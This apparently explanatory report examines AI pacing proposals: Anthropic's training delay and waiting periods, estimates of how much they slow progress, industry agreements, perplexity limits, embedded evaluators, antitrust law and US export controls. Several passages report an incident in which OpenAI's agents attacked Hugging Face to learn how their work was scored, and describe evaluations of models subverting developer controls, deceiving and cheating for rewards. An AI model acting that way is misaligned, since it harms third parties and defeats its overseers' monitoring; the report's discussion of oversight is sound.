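Amodei said the training delay was meant to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. The company will extend the delay if it judges its own progress on safety and security to be unsatisfactory by January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026).

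#### What outsiders can check

Under StanislavKrym's post on the announcement, the commenter Archimedes asked whether the delay might be an ordinary gap between models. Anthropic could have just finished pretraining a model and already planned to spend the winter on its later training stages. Outsiders couldn't tell the difference. Another commenter replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake delay. This is plausible, since many employees must know the training schedule, but it is a reason to trust the company, not proof. The release date won't settle the question either, because six weeks is well within the normal variation between releases.

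The best hope for checking is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with employee-like access. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, whom Amodei considers essential to verifying any promise about pacing. They could look at training schedules, staff lists and records of which model did which work. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because a government can impose serious penalties. An embedded evaluator could reveal that Anthropic had used a new model on day 10, but could not penalize the company.

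The waiting period also needs a more exact definition before anyone can verify it. Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model. If the waiting period starts only when training ends, a company might use a nearly finished checkpoint from three weeks earlier and lose very little. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights, and then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days has passed. The hash proves which version the developer had and when, without revealing the weights. The auditor would still need usage records to confirm that nobody had broken the rule.

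The proposal would let the developer continue training during the wait. Blocking training as well would encourage developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing. The auditor could also approve early use in an emergency, for example if a newly trained model could stop another model that was already causing harm.

Two weeks may be too short for the tests to find much. annawang expects problems that involve swarms of agents, long tasks or memory to take longer to appear, and would start with a wait of about 10 days that might grow to 90. The Hugging Face incident supports this, because the security alert that led OpenAI to uncover the agents' activity came 68 days after their first message.

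### Why a six-week delay may buy only a few days

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its model implies that Anthropic's six-week training delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic has delayed one training run while its research continues.

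As an invented example, suppose AI tools already let a company do research at twice its unaided speed, and its next model would raise this to 2.2 times. The company delays that model by six weeks but keeps working with the existing one. In those weeks it gets through 12 weeks' worth of unaided research, compared with 13.2 if it had had the new model. When the new model arrives, the company makes up the missing 1.2 weeks' worth in about four days. Its later milestones therefore slip by four days. In general:

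**slip = delay × (1 − research speed with the old model / research speed with the new model)**

The slip would be two weeks if the new model would have raised the speed to three times, and the full six weeks if all research had stopped during the delay.

The slip may be even smaller. The delayed run can use whatever methods the company discovers in the meantime, so the model may be better than one trained in November. The company can also run other experiments on the chips it had reserved.

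The six-week delay may hurt Anthropic far more than it helps the world. Amodei may be right that it is a real sacrifice, because customers might get the new model six weeks later. But the length of a product delay is a poor measure of how much time safety researchers gain before the abilities they worry about arrive. The delay's main benefit is probably that Anthropic won't have a more dangerous model for others to steal until its security is better. An estimate of when capabilities arrive doesn't include this benefit.

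### What a waiting period buys

A waiting period has more effect because it applies to one model after another. Häggström (2026) calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that if six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that Anthropic could no longer stop, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. He assumes that no progress happens during the waits, which he considers generous to Amodei. By the formula above, if each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one did, each wait delays progress by less than five days, and all six delay it by 28 days.

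More detailed estimates also come out well below 84 days for a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model of takeoff, the period in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates. They put the delay to superintelligence at 37 days, because research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Their figures and Lifland's look inconsistent until one compares the outcomes:

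| What is delayed | 14-day wait | Longer wait | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days' wait) | Lifland |
| AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | About 3.5–5 months (60–90 days' wait) | Lifland |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) | Gould and Bostock |

The outcomes are listed in the order the forecasters expect them, and the delay grows with each one because more models have had to wait by then. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so although they fit together well, they do not confirm one another. If that modelling is wrong about how much AI speeds up research, every row in the table is wrong. Lifland's figures are also medians of wide distributions.

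Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement to a model, which he calls generous. His 14-day figures assume the wait lasts throughout takeoff. Anthropic has promised less, since its wait is an experiment and covers only models that advance the frontier.

The effect of a delay also depends on who waits. Amodei wants the law to impose the 60 to 90 days on every frontier company, whereas the 14 days apply only to Anthropic. The world reaches a milestone when the first developer does, so one company's wait delays the milestone in full only if nobody else gets there sooner. Suppose a 14-day wait sets Anthropic back by 37 days, and a rival that was 10 days behind doesn't wait. The milestone is then delayed by only 10 days, and the less cautious company reaches it first.

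Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A 126-day delay is about a third of a year. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals, in their current form, would not gain the time he asked for. He would, however, let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, and considers even the 14-day version useful practice.

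### Pacing or pausing?

Amodei supports slowing down now but didn't in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. He argues that models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show what can go wrong, so he thinks researchers could use the extra time. But he still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes that careful developers can make the risks very small. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

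The AI Futures Project disagrees about how much time safety research needs. Lifland doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, and thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the US is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

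The group also favours a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Unlike delaying a single training run, a cap also slows research with the existing model. In the invented example, that research made up all but four days of the six-week delay.

Some people want a pause because they think very little time is left. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to stop until alignment and security are much better. If he is right, a plan that gains a month or two is inadequate, and so is one that depends on years of legislation. Jurkovic likewise concludes that in many of the futures where alignment proves hard, avoiding catastrophe requires a pause or aggressive pacing within the next 6 to 12 months.

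#### Should one company stop alone?

Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei's September proposal to mean slowing to about 50 km/h, but revised that to 85 after reading about the 14 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world must take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do, so Anthropic should adopt the longer pause without waiting for OpenAI.

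RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic with a calculation. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops powerful AI first, but only 60% if someone else does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. For example, if Anthropic has a 40% chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 60%, or 68%. If Anthropic drops out and nothing else changes, it falls to 60%.

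But people who want Anthropic to stop want it to do so publicly, as a warning, and expect this to change how others act. In this example, stopping is better if it makes the remaining companies careful enough, or governments strict enough, to raise the 60% above 68%. Nobody knows whether it would. The 80% is also doubtful, since a company's own staff are likely to get this kind of estimate wrong in their favour.

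The commenter argues against dropping out, which doesn't justify choosing 14 days over 60. Competition explains that choice better. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 60 days while its rivals didn't could lose its lead, but with a 14-day wait it might lose only part of it. So 14 days is about the longest wait a company can offer if it wants to stay in front, but that doesn't show that 14 days is enough.

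#### What slowing down costs

Slowing down also postpones the benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a year's delay could mean many more deaths. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. It also argues that AI's rapid progress depends on momentum in investment, so a pause would frighten investors and the field might be unable to restart.

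The strength of this objection depends mostly on whether development would resume after a pause. Suppose powerful AI would bring 50 years of benefits, and the risk of a catastrophe that destroys them all is 20%. A one-year delay loses 2% of the benefits, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk below about 18.4%. If there is also a 10% chance that development never resumes, the delay has to lower the risk below about 9.3%. This calculation treats a world without powerful AI as no better than a catastrophe, which is close to wolajacy's view but not to most people's. wolajacy's argument is weak against a 14-day wait, which gives investors no reason to think that progress is over.

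Slowing down would also shrink a country's lead. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the US has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back. How much precaution the US can take depends on the size of its lead, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese developers kept their own pace, the 37 days lost to a 14-day wait would use up about 10% to 20% of such a lead, and the 126 days lost to a 60-day wait would use up between a third and two-thirds. The loss would be smaller if developers that rely on distillation slowed down too. But the slowdown Lifland thinks is necessary would last many years, longer than the US lead, so it would need China's agreement.

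## Can competing developers hold one another to common rules?

A pause or cap that covers every leading developer takes an agreement among competitors, and companies have signed or proposed several since 2024. To hold a competitor to anything, an agreement needs five parts:

- a measure that all parties calculate in the same way
- a trigger, meaning the result that sets the rule in motion
- a duty, meaning what a company must then do or stop doing
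- a way to check that it has complied
- a cost for breaking the rule.

For example, two companies might test every new model on the same hacking tasks. If a model solves more than half of them, its developer keeps it out of general release for 90 days. An auditor inspects the test results and usage records, and a company caught releasing early pays $800 million. The agreement could still fail if an early release earns $500 million and the auditor catches only half of all breaches, because the expected penalty is then only $400 million. The penalty needed to deter cheating falls as the auditor catches more breaches.

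### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out one of the more complete designs. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails these tests, its developer pauses the related research and tells the others, who pause similar work. They study the ability, add precautions, and resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

With a shared pause, a developer loses less by reporting a failed test. If a developer with a two-month lead stops alone for six weeks, it has about two weeks of its lead left. If its rivals stop as well, it keeps the full two months. Under coordinated pausing, Anthropic and Google would have had to halt comparable work after OpenAI's announcement about Astra in August 2026. Instead, OpenAI paused some of its training alone.

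Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in what makes developers comply. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, hire the same auditor and agree to act on its findings, or pause because the law requires it. All four depend on good tests for dangerous abilities. A faulty test could make the whole industry pause unnecessarily, and a developer that wants to keep working has a reason not to test thoroughly.

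### Promises made in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it couldn't keep below that point.

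METR counts twelve of the 20 as having a published policy. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed the commitments but is not among the twelve. Several of the twelve, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published their policies in the last days before the Paris summit. xAI produced a draft, missed its own deadline for the final version and finished it in August 2025. That month, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitment by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro months earlier without publishing its safety tests at the time. Google denied this, and nothing further happened to it.

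The companies wrote and published documents because of the deadline, and anyone can check that part of the promise online. The promise not to build a model is much weaker than it sounds, because each company sets its own thresholds and can rewrite them. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unconditional promise to pause is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, as is OpenAI's clause on careless rivals. Both companies could answer that their current frameworks define what they consider intolerable, and the commitments give nobody the authority to overrule them.

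Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. In March 2025 its members, by then including Amazon and Meta, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one member learns of a new jailbreak, for example, the others can test their own classifiers against it before attackers do. Members have good reason to keep this kind of promise, since one that shares nothing can expect to hear less from the others. But the agreement doesn't require any member to delay a model, and outsiders can't see how much the members tell one another.

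### From the employees' statement to the White House

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that now has 1,386 signatures. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement says this effort is needed because competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

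The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and the chief scientist of Meta AI. These people can influence their companies' plans, but the statement commits none of them to anything. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said in a comment that he signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. He also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

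Amodei's September essay came closer to a plan. Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
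3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded publicly on 12 September, the day the essay appeared. Altman pledged that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need a waiver from competition law, and that Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for one. The rivals quickly agreed on the need for a slowdown, but the plan's second step still gave no figure.

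Seventeen days later, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".) The signatories were Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Amodei and Musk. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

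- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

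The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it says laws may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

The four layers resemble how banks organise their risk controls, and they would probably have helped at OpenAI, where separate teams noticed parts of the agents' behaviour before the attack on Hugging Face. But they cover only how a company supervises itself, and it can satisfy all four while developing models as fast as it likes. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as companies accepting responsibility. The accord did have some effect, since OpenAI signed agreements with outside assessors seven weeks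 later and presented them as fulfilling it.

### A limit based on perplexity

None of these documents contained a shared measure of how far a model has advanced. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training.

A language model reads text as tokens. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every possible next one. Suppose that a text has three tokens, and that the model had given them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64. Invert it to get 64, then take the cube root, because there are three tokens. The perplexity is 4, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to pick from four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each of the three tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. For N tokens with probabilities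 p₁ to p_N, the formula is:

**perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)**

Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. In the example, the loss falls from 1.39 to 0.69. OpenAI calculates the loss on internal source code that it keeps out of training, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Between those two losses, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, which means the probability that a model typically gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

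Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He also wants them to agree on common tests and ways to check one another's safety claims. But as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should apply.

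On 30 November, Altman and Brockman included the idea in a wider proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits would move over time, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control to it.

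Perplexity has an advantage over most tests of capability because a developer can calculate it during pretraining, before the model has learned to work as an agent. A limit on it could therefore take effect before internal deployment as well as before release. But nobody knows in advance which abilities a model will have at a given score. Pachocki expects the next group of new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks they could include breakthroughs in how to train AI, possibly as early as 2027. A limit just above 0.70 would stop companies in time if he is right, but not if the same abilities arrive at 0.73.

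#### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that in Kaplan's own data, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. The published figures in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. A loss limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved until late 2025.

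A limit on pretraining alone could also make matters worse. Companies that reached it would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". The agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn how OpenAI scored their work show what can go wrong when models pursue a high score. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods, then jump well past the limit once it was lifted.

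Scores from different companies aren't comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code and divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, with a total loss of 200. One company splits the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200, so the loss per token is 0.8 for the first model and 1.0 for the second. If companies had to stop once loss per token fell below 0.9, only the first would have to stop.

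Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A lower loss means a stronger model, so a company near the limit would want its loss to look high. It could keep code like the test code out of the training data. The model would then improve at everything else while its score hardly changed.

These objections rule out a limit on perplexity alone, which is not quite what Pachocki proposed. Several have partial remedies. An outside evaluator could test every company's models on the same secret text and calculate the loss per character instead of per token. Developers could add other limits, such as on the computing used for reinforcement learning or on results in a common set of tests, and stop when a model reached any one of them. Mowshowitz believes that perplexity misses at least half the picture, but still finds it useful for tracking how a single company's models improve over time, which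 doesn't require scores to be comparable between companies.

#### How the attempts compare

The employees' statement contains none of the five parts of an agreement, since it asks for help in creating them. The others look like this:

| | Measure | Trigger | Duty | Check | Cost of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Each company's own | Each company's own | Don't develop or deploy | Mostly the company's own reports | Bad publicity |
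| Frontier Model Forum | None | Discovery of a threat, flaw or worrying ability | Share information | None that outsiders can see | Other members may share less |
| Amodei's plan | Not chosen | Not chosen | Keep to common standards and limits on pace | Embedded evaluators | None without a law |
| White House Accord | None | None | Maintain four layers of control | Outside auditor and board committee | Bad publicity |
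| Perplexity limits | Loss and other measurements | Not set | Stop until monitoring is good enough | Checks between developers, not yet designed | None stated |

No row in the table is complete. The perplexity proposal comes closest to having a measure, and Amodei's plan handles checking best. The two fit together quite well because an embedded evaluator could measure the loss. But neither specifies what happens to a company that crosses the limit.

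### What an embedded evaluator can find out

Until recently, outside testers usually saw a model only when it was almost ready for release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that two outside groups had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper distinguishes three levels of access to the model itself. Embedding testers in the company that developed the model also gives them access to the company.

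| Access | What the evaluator can do | What this can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Some dangerous abilities and gaps in safeguards |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities of tokens | More precise estimates of ability |
| White-box | Examine all the model's internal workings and retrain it | Abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out |
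| Embedded | Follow training, testing and internal use as they happen | Whether the company does what it says it does |

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers, is one of the groups that now do this work.

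Under a pacing agreement, an embedded evaluator could use records to confirm that a loss score came from the agreed text and to check training dates and waiting periods. Confirming that a model has no hidden dangerous ability is much harder, because a test that finds nothing may have been the wrong test. An evaluator also can't vouch for projects it isn't allowed to see.

#### What has begun

METR already used internal data in its two assessments of automated research at Anthropic. Anthropic has promised continuing, employee-like access, which goes further than a one-off review.

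On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They want to know whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone would notice it in the models' reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower, six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for rewards.

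Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the partners credible and the work valuable, but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman pledged in September. Apollo Research describes its access as "scoped", meaning limited to agreed areas. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo says OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which may leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. The public knows about these limits because Apollo insisted on the right to explain them. An evaluator without that right might have to report that it found no problem without disclosing that it had been unable to look.

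#### Who pays and who appoints

So far the developers choose their evaluators and set the terms. Karpf expects pay to be a problem too. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the company pays its evaluators that much, he argues, they depend on it. If someone else pays them a fifth as much to work beside Anthropic's staff and analyse the same data, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its accountants, Arthur Andersen.

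An evaluator that works unpaid, as METR did on the Hugging Face incident, still depends on the developer if the developer controls access. Evaluators would be more independent if every frontier company paid into a common fund according to its revenue and a public body assigned evaluators whom the company couldn't dismiss. They would also need some influence over the company's decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little effect on what a company actually decides.

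### When does coordination become collusion?

Competition law exists largely to stop the kind of restraint a pacing agreement would impose. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. A promise among the leading companies to hold back better products looks like a textbook example of such an agreement, even if their motive is safety.

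A safety motive may not help developers much if they agree to limit competition. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. Safety standards are often lawful, but an agreement based on the claim that competition makes AI dangerous would run into this precedent.

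No court has yet ruled on an agreement to pace AI. General principles suggest roughly the following:

| What competitors do | Legal risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Warn one another about a jailbreak or an attempted theft | Low | It protects customers and doesn't restrict what anyone sells |
| Ask Congress together for a law | Low | US law protects joint appeals to government |
| Write test methods that any developer may use | Fairly low | It resembles ordinary technical standard-setting |
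| Pause separately, each for its own reasons | Low | There is no agreement, though calling on rivals to follow may confuse the matter |
| Privately exchange training schedules or release dates | High | Rivals could use the information to limit competition |
| Agree to delay releases or stay below a capability limit | Highest | It directly restricts what customers can buy |

The exchanges that carry the least risk also do the least to slow developers down. Checking a limit also requires facts about unreleased models, which competitors shouldn't share with one another in private. Alaga and Schuett's common auditor would reduce that problem, because it could see each company's figures and tell the others only whether a model had exceeded the limit. Publishing the figures, as Pachocki and Kaplan did, also avoids a secret exchange, although OpenAI acknowledged that this shows competitors how far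 along it is.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the suit's name for Musk's AI company). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Stan describes the complaint as built from the executives' public statements, including the exchange about the waiver. The writer Amee Vanderpool says it also cites the employees' statement from July.

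Judging by the executives' public statements, the case looks weak, because welcoming a rival's proposal does not amount to agreeing to it, and none of the four companies had accepted a common limit by then. But a plaintiff who wins such a case can recover three times the loss, so if a real agreement cost ten million subscribers $10 each, the companies would owe $300 million. Company lawyers will probably advise executives to say less to one another about both safety and pace.

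#### What permission would change

Companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360 reported the administration's response under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

Whether a slowdown would protect the leading companies depends on its form. If every company pauses at once, the leader keeps its lead. Under a six-month cap on capability, a company three months behind can catch up while the leader waits at the limit. The accusation that a slowdown is meant to shield the leaders from competition is therefore more plausible for a general pause than for a cap, unless the safeguards required to go beyond the cap are so expensive that only the largest companies can afford them.

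Developers may not need an exemption for everything. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For instance, they can describe a plan to the Department of Justice and ask whether it would object. A favourable letter would reassure them about the government, but it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs like the four consumers from suing. The White House Accord doesn't protect them either if they move from discussing standards to discussing release dates at their regular meetings. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that oil companies couldn't defend a price-fixing scheme by pointing to officials' informal approval.

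An act of Congress could block private suits as well. By permitting pacing agreements, it would also let companies write in a penalty and collect it, which no attempt so far has been able to do. Courts won't enforce an illegal contract, so a company that breaks an unlawful pacing agreement owes its partners nothing. Congress could limit the danger of collusion by making the permission temporary, having an official attend the meetings, publishing the minutes, and excluding any discussion of prices, customers or hiring.

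### Should the companies be setting the pace at all?

Karpf's main objection would remain even if the companies had perfect measures and full legal permission. He accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but doesn't think an industry should design its own regulation. In his view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which wants the government to require testing and auditing that it already does. He also thinks the company can revise the proposals whenever they get in its way. He would rather regulators use the powers they have. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could enforce the law much more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

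The record since 2024 mostly supports him. Companies wrote the Seoul thresholds themselves and later loosened some of their promises. OpenAI chose its assessors and, according to Apollo Research, then restricted what they could examine. Anthropic decided how much of METR's evidence the public could read. The companies need not have acted in bad faith, since each had a reason that sounded sensible, such as keeping secrets from competitors. Altman said in the autumn that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. That is a good principle for a company's own safeguards, but a common limit works only if each company bases its conduct on what its rivals do.

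Voluntary work by the companies is still useful preparation for a law, even where it restrains nobody. The companies know things that regulators don't, and a government that wanted to limit capability tomorrow would need loss figures, test methods and evaluators that are only now being developed. But it would be a mistake to let the companies also decide which results should make them stop. The US government left that decision to them in September.

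## What changes when a government decides who may use a model?

The White House Accord of September 2026 left companies to police themselves. Three months earlier, the US government had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market in one evening and limited OpenAI's next model to a small group of customers. It did so without an AI licensing law, just after President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement.

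| Date in 2026 | What happened | Legal power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump orders a voluntary review of new models | The president's general authority; no specific statute |
| 12 June | Commerce Department requires a licence before any foreign person uses Fable 5 or Mythos 5; Anthropic disables both | Export Control Reform Act and Export Administration Regulations |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts some trusted partners for Mythos 5 | An exception to the same licence requirement |
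| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group | None; the government made a request |
| 30 June | Commerce drops the licence requirement, and Fable 5 starts to return the next day | Withdrawal of its own requirement |
| 8 July | News that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch | None made public |

### The voluntary review

The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a review of "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. The draft had allowed 90 days, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive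 Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House postponed an earlier signing because of worries about American competitiveness.

The 30-day review comes before trusted partners get the model, so it can delay defenders as well as the public. In the earlier illustration, defenders had a head start of 1.5 months against a closed rival and five months against an open-weight one. If the leader and the closed rival both go through a 30-day review, the head start stays at 1.5 months because the defenders' access and the rival's release are delayed equally. Against an open-weight rival abroad that faces no review, the head start shrinks from five months to about four.

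Anthropic's own selection reached rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities last. The order directs agencies to help them get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, which could help with the backlog of repairs.

Trump didn't need a new law for this, since a president can instruct agencies and invite companies to cooperate. Just Security pointed out, however, that a compulsory system would need either an existing statute, which the order doesn't invoke, or a new one from Congress. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026), also published in Just Security, argued that the order could form the basis of a workable system but should have been mandatory.

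### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This applied in every country and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the US. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

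Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

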